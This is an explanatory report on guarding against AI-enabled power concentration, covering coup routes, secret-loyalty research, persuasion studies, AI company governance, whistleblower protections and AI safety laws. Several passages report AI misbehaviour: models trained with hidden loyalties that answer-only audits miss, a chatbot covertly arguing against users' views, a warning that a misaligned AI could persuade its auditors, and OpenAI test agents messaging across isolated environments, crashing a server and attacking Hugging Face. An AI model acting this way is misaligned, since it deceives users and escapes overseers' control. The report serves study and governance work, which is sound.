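One route to seizing power is to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. A president who commanded an automated army could order it to close the legislature, with no officers to refuse. In a second route, someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to be loyal to them. Governments and armed forces adopt the model because it seems to work well, and it later helps that person take over. The third route is exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would give a handful of people the equivalent of a huge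 staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers while everyone else had only older models.

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains why the first route would appeal to a dictator. A talented general can win wars but can also lead a coup, so dictators have usually preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates and governed badly as a result. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that AI gives dictators a way to avoid this trade-off, since it can watch subordinates more closely or replace them.

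Using AI to seize power only works if the AI obeys. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that people who want power may hesitate to try this if they fear the AI will turn on them. Progress on AI alignment would remove that fear, so it could make one part of the human alignment problem worse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for each route:

- Developers should train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and write the same rule into government contracts.
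- Outside experts should audit models for secret loyalties, and developers should tighten security so that nobody can tamper with training.
- Developers should share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them to itself.
- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no one person should control enough of it to stage a coup.

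Some of these rules are hard to write. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* asks what an AI system should do with an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down later. Obeying could help a president break the law, but refusing would put the system's own legal forecast above the government's instructions. Safeguards against one group can also strengthen another. 80,000 Hours observes that closer government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

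Some researchers study secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can already train simple versions into models with public weights, and that audits that examine only a model's answers miss them. It adds that one widely available model regularly consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the team's plans for further work, which include building such models and testing whether existing defences catch them. MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, has a stream on the subject led by Alfie Lamerton and Joe Kwon.

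Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on large-scale risks, invited proposals in twelve areas, from auditing models to overseeing autonomous weapons. It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, and applications closed on 2 July 2026. Forethought reports that it advises staff at frontier AI companies and that 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration second among the world's problems.

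*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting without one account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a government can notice and stop a company that is becoming too powerful. These numbers rest largely on gut feeling. Still, the reasoning is a useful warning against concentrating on the character of a few chief executives, because the most dangerous person may be the head of government who is supposed to supervise them.

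### Whether ethics lessons change behaviour

Most universities teach ethics, but until recently hardly anyone had checked whether it changes what students do outside class. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested this in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion.

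The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the lesson, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards the figure was 45 per cent among students who had studied meat, and still 52 per cent among those who had studied charity. Students who had studied meat were also more likely to agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical (43 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity).

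Receipts are much better evidence than students' own reports of whether they have become better people. A second study by the same researchers (2021) found a similar fall in meat buying, from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases, with no change among students who had no lesson. The first study couldn't show which part of the teaching mattered, and the teaching assistants may have influenced students as much as the philosophy did.

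A career in ethics does not clearly improve people's conduct, even if a single lesson can change it. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. They asked about voting, phoning one's mother, giving blood and other everyday conduct, and checked some of the answers against records. Ethicists held stricter views on some questions, but they did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of them. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, yet 37 per cent had eaten some at their last evening meal.

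In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel (2009) found that obscure modern ethics books, which mainly specialists borrow, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than similar books in other areas of philosophy. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey of professors in German-speaking countries and got much the same result, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat.

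These findings are compatible. The students studied one specific act, and they could choose an alternative from the same menu at a similar price. Studying ethics in general doesn't point to a particular change, and a professor has years to find reasons not to change. Comparing professions also can't rule out that ethicists would have behaved worse without their training.

An executive who decides that the next AI model is too dangerous to build gives up far more than someone who chooses a meal without beef. A course for AI leaders would therefore have the best chance of changing narrow decisions where the safer option requires little sacrifice, such as letting outsiders test a model before release. No study covered here has tested such a course.

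### Drugs for better morals

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think education is too slow. In a 2008 paper and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and feel much worse about causing harm than about failing to prevent it. These tendencies were good enough when one person could kill only a few others, but are much less adequate when small groups can make weapons of mass destruction and billions of people together change the climate.

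Persson and Savulescu add that causing harm is generally easier than doing good. A driver can kill several pedestrians in a second, but few people get the chance to save as many. Each increase in human power therefore raises the potential for harm more than the potential for good, and making people cleverer without making them kinder adds to the danger. They conclude that scientists should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside ordinary moral education.

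John Harris, another philosopher, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He objects to treatments that would make people unable to do wrong. Drawing on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand but "free to fall", he argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must. He also doubts that a drug could target the right feelings, because the capacity for strong dislike is useful when its object deserves it. He prefers to improve reasoning, because racism, for example, depends partly on false beliefs that evidence and education can correct.

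Persson and Savulescu answered that kind people are no less free than cruel ones. Someone who finds torture unthinkable still makes choices, and a treatment that made others more like them would leave those people just as free. They also imagined a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind only when they are about to do something terrible. They accepted that this would take away some freedom, but thought preventing murders might be worth the loss.

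Their first reply answers Harris's objection to mild treatments, but the machine is a good example of what he feared. For now the dispute is mostly theoretical, because nobody has a drug that reliably makes people more moral. Persson and Savulescu pointed to oxytocin, a hormone that had seemed to make people more trusting, but Declerck and colleagues (2020) found no such general effect when they repeated the best-known experiment with far more participants. Even if a drug worked, the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer, and a government that could force it on them would need to be trustworthy already.

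Embryo selection would raise the same issue a generation earlier. Althaus and Baumann suggest that if parents ever use genetic technology to have extremely intelligent children, it may be particularly important to also select against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies, but they urge extreme caution about unintended effects.

### AI as a persuader

Talking to people is a far older way of changing them than drugs, and AI has become very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the British policy issues they would argue about, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for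 prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI could therefore fit around 37 factual claims into a conversation, compared with about 12 under the restrictions.

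In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, canvassers who had worked for a professional fundraising firm raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable after four and a half months.

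People also have to stay in the conversation for a chatbot to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to a chatbot they had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

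The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to the site to encourage talk about economics. Low exposure only partly explains the small effect. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained discussion. The hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it.

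A determined company could do more than this experiment did, for example by training a model to be persuasive instead of only instructing it, but it would also run a greater risk of getting caught. These results are reassuring about secret influence through everyday chat, but much less so about open campaigns by whoever controls the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for. They also warn that a misaligned AI might persuade the people meant to audit it.

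Persuasion could in principle work on the powerful too. Changing a few minds can matter a great deal when only a few people control a dangerous technology, a point Bostrom makes about rival states. But these studies tested ordinary adults with little at stake in the answer, whereas a chief executive whose fortune depends on the next model has a strong reason to keep looking for counterarguments.

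### When changing minds respects people's agency

One way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the method would still work if the other person fully understood it. A teacher can announce that a class is about whether to eat meat, and the lesson still works. The hidden instruction that Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot depended on users not knowing about it. A drug could pass this test if a patient asked for it after hearing what it does, but not if a government put it in the water supply.

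People need a fair chance to judge what an AI tells them, even when it admits from the start that it wants to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. An AI that sends someone 37 claims in 15 minutes may leave them no time to check any. Respecting that person's agency would mean sending fewer claims, making sure they were true, and including the strongest objections. This would probably make the AI less persuasive.

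Powerful people have less reason than ordinary citizens to object to demands on their character. Nobody has to run a government or a frontier AI company, so the public can reasonably make background checks or ethics training a condition of doing so, as it already does for people who handle state secrets. This argument justifies testing candidates and teaching them openly, but not deceiving or drugging them. It also doesn't justify using the same methods on voters, who haven't sought these positions.

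## Boards, trusts and whistleblowers inside AI companies

Screening and ethics courses do little to restrain a founder who already controls a company. Directors who can dismiss the chief executive, or an engineer who reports a danger to the authorities, may still be able to stop that founder.

In most American companies, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. Shareholders usually want profit, so directors who give up revenue for safety may lose their seats. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to weaken this pressure by changing what directors owe to shareholders and by giving someone other than ordinary shareholders the power to choose directors.

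### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Both companies are now public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

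The difference would matter most if someone tried to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the forum.

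This duty protects directors who want to put safety first, but it does little to compel directors who don't. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors struck the balance, so a bystander harmed by a model could not sue on those grounds. Courts also accept most decisions by informed directors with no personal interest in the outcome. A board could release a risky model, argue that humanity benefits when a responsible company leads the field, and probably win in court. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask how anyone would measure that.

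Few public benefit corporations have sold shares on a stock exchange, and those that have, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. There is little evidence of how such a company behaves when its public purpose becomes very expensive.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

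The investors and staff had no vote, but the board depended on both. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could legally have held out, but they might have been left governing a company with almost no staff.

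An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, although people often describe the episode as a defeat of safety by profit. The directors also gave staff very little explanation. The episode therefore doesn't show how employees would treat a board that stopped a model and published its evidence that the model was dangerous. It does show that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little practical effect if the staff will leave with him.

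### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI later proposed ending its nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan and obtained changes. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of it. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that it was unusual for a minority owner to have this kind of oversight.

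A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the foundation's main powers:

- Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or issue new shares that carry a vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
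- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission.

A public benefit corporation ordinarily has to balance profit against other interests, but the rule on safety decisions excludes profit entirely. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original proposal.

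The weak point is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Former OpenAI employee Page Hedley observed in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that this undermines the foundation's power to hire and fire, since its directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. At first, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who chairs the safety committee, was the only foundation director who was not also a director of the company. The memorandum required a second such director within a year. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, which seems to meet that requirement.

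The foundation also has a financial reason to keep the company growing. Not For Private Gain (2026) values the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If delaying a model reduced the company's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $2 billion it could otherwise spend on charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

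### Whether OpenAI's safety committee uses its power

When the restructuring went through, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, where Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He also said nobody had pushed back.

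This is the best public evidence that any of these structures has changed what a frontier developer did. It is still limited, because the public doesn't know why the committee asked for the delays or how long they lasted. The company didn't resist, so the testimony also doesn't show what would happen if the committee tried to block a release that Altman and the investors badly wanted. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, which stands unless the committee steps in to change it.

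OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during testing, so a power to stop releases would not have prevented the attack. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it can intervene only if it knows what is happening. Not For Private Gain reports that staff had noticed as early as May that agents in supposedly separate test environments were exchanging messages. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

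Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. A few full-time staff with access to the company's incident reports might help the committee more than another legal power would.

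### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and the trust is set up with the aim of insulating them from any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic announced the recent addition of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

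According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and later three. Critics doubted that this gave it real control. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details.

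The trust did not always use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. In a tie, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would normally have had the deciding vote.

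Anthropic redesigned its voting rights before it listed on the stock exchange in November 2026. The *Form S-1* describes five classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
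| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new Class F would give the founders extra voting power for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Class F is a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and that percentage doesn't shrink when Anthropic sells more stock. The founders would therefore win an ordinary resolution even if every other shareholder opposed them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that if a majority of the remaining founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

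The *Form S-1* states on its cover that the trust "generally" elects and removes a majority of the board. The word "generally" matters because, as Ortutay explains, the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. The other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

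The structure protects Anthropic's founders from outside investors much better than it protects the public from the founders. If the founders want to release a model that the trustees think too dangerous, and the trust's three directors vote against the release while the founders' three vote for it, the seventh director decides. If that director sides with the founders, the trust can't replace them without the nominating committee's consent. If investors want a quick release that the founders think too dangerous, the investors can't outvote the founders, and the trust has no financial reason to help the investors.

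That is a benefit as long as the founders are more cautious than the market, but they can't count on staying in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks more like a good general governance body than one built for AI safety.

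The trust also has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, according to Popular AI's account of the *Form S-1*, so it acts mainly through the directors it chooses and the advice it gives. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to leave decisions about releasing dangerous models to the board. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The structure therefore still depends on selecting the right people, a problem it was supposed to ease.

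There is no public record of the trust making Anthropic hold back a model. Amodei himself announced the company's delay to a training run in November 2026, so the delay is evidence of his own choice and doesn't show what the trust could make him do. As loops notes, Anthropic has to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could have changed some decisions by objecting quietly at that stage, but outsiders would have no way to know.

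### What employees can reveal

Trustees, part-time directors and governments depend on others to tell them what is going wrong, and employees often know first. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17 per cent of detections, the same share as auditors (10 per cent) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent) combined. The media and industry regulators accounted for 13 per cent each.

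In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee who spoke up was named, that employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing important responsibilities. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. A federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers. Employees brought 41 per cent of the frauds to light in health care, where that law often applies, compared with 14 per cent in industries where it rarely does. The industries differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

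AI risk is harder to report than fraud. An accountant who finds false invoices can show them to a prosecutor, but an engineer who thinks a model might deceive its operators may have only worrying test results that a colleague could reasonably interpret differently. Releasing the model also might not be illegal.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report appeared, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. OpenAI said it had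 never taken back anyone's earned shares.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that ban criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

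Publicity led OpenAI to drop its exit terms within days, a faster and clearer effect than any board or trust described here has had. But those terms were hard to defend once people could read them. A dispute over whether a model is safe would be much less clear-cut, and the evidence would usually be confidential.

### Legal protection and advice

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, closed part of the gap that the letter described. It protects whistleblowing employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks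 and report serious incidents.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a safety team would qualify, but a salesperson who overheard the same facts probably would not. Covered employees are protected if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but not if they go to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors and officers on the reports every quarter. These briefings could help boards by giving them a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

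US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report lawbreaking or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Someone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights. The bill as introduced offered whistleblowers no share of any fine. Going by Dyck, Morse and Zingales's figures, it would make speaking up less damaging to whistleblowers but leave out the incentive that seems to bring more employees forward. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act.

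An engineer who notices something alarming may not know whether it is serious or whether any of these laws applies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people working in AI companies, runs a service called Third Opinion to help them judge whether a concern is serious. They can ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The group has also campaigned for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, so that outsiders can check them and employees can read them before they need them.

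Another nonprofit, Psst, offers a digital safe where workers can leave information for its lawyers. The lawyers look for others with similar concerns so that nobody has to come forward alone. Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network support whistleblowers from many industries and can also help people in AI. These groups can lower the personal risk of speaking up, but there is little public evidence yet of how often their help has changed a decision about a model.

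### When many employees have doubts

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

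OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's second point is sound, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any release. But both companies keep the decision for themselves, and neither commits to stopping at any particular point.

Employees have more power over that decision than SB 53 gives them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision to fire Sam Altman in four days by threatening to leave, and a company would also struggle to train a model if most of its researchers refused to work on it. The threat at OpenAI worked because about nine in ten employees signed a letter with a single demand. Employees would find it much harder to agree on a letter if they disagreed about whether to repair a model, keep it inside the company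 or stop training altogether.

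## Laws, audits and public ratings of AI companies

When a company's directors and staff are willing to take a risk with other people's lives, a government can still make that risk expensive. The economist Gary Becker worked out the basic theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A purely self-interested firm obeys a rule if

pF > G,

where p, F and G are the chance of getting caught, the penalty and the gain, as they were for the employee tempted to steal. That employee would lose the loot if caught, but a company that released a model too early keeps the customers it won, so the expected penalty has to exceed the whole gain.

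### What a million-dollar fine deters

The text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the State Senate's website allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the expected fine is at most $500,000, so the fine alone deters only breaches worth less than that to the developer. The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so even the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest of them.

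If a new model would add 5 per cent to that smallest company's revenue, or $25 million a year, and all of it were profit, each week of delay would cost about $480,000. The company would run a one-week safety test rather than risk the fine, but it would skip a two-week test. A developer with a hundred times the revenue would lose $48 million for each week of delay, so it would risk the fine rather than run even a two-hour test.

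Later violations can cost up to $3 million each. A developer that broke the rules ten times, with a 50 per cent chance of detection each time, could expect to pay at most about $13 million, or $1.3 million per violation.

Reputation and liability can add much more. The fuller condition is

p(F + R) + L > G,

where R is the profit a company loses when customers, staff or investors learn of the breach, and L is the damages it can expect to pay in court. If exposure would cost the company a contract worth $20 million in profit, the expected cost of a breach rises from $500,000 to $10.5 million. If the breach also has one chance in a thousand of causing an accident for which a court would award $1 billion, L adds another $1 million.

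Neither addition is dependable. Customers may not hear about the breach, and many will care more about which model writes the best code. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, although they may be able to sue under other laws. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it no extra reason to avoid a disaster ten times worse than one that would bankrupt it.

New York's legislators cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90 per cent before it took effect, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Better detection can't make up for the cut. If a company has even odds of being caught, the expected fine for a first breach is now $500,000, compared with $5 million under the original maximum. Catching every breach would raise it only to $1 million.

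### What three states require

California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois borrowed most of its structure. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, lists those duties.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. When the company releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, it normally sends the state a confidential summary of the risks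 from internal use. It may not make materially false statements about any of this. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
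| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |

New York assigns enforcement to a regulator as well as a prosecutor. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will review incident reports, write detailed rules and charge large developers for its running costs. A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day. The act lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

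Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but not for weakening the framework beforehand. A developer that changes its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore decide which commitments the state can enforce, as they do in New York.

Those promises are also hard to check. Akerman, another law firm, observes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The August 2025 draft of SB 53 that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed had a section on independent audits, but the enacted law does not. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require an independent third party to audit large developers' compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit requirement is an attempt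 to raise p in the formula.

### The European code

The European Union instead set higher fines. Its AI Act allows it to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the expected fine is $750 million, which is 1,500 times the expected fine for a first violation in New York.

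The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to explain how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they meet the requirements another way. The requirements took effect for new models in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. They have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter,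 and Meta refused to sign.

### Federal bills and voluntary promises

The United States has no comparable federal law. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the administration as relying on developers' voluntary cooperation, with a focus on cybersecurity and national security. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge, possibly in court, state AI laws they considered too onerous.

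*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for checks. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties and let the government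 limit how fast capabilities grow.

SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and it has just one. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI progress.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the same date. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

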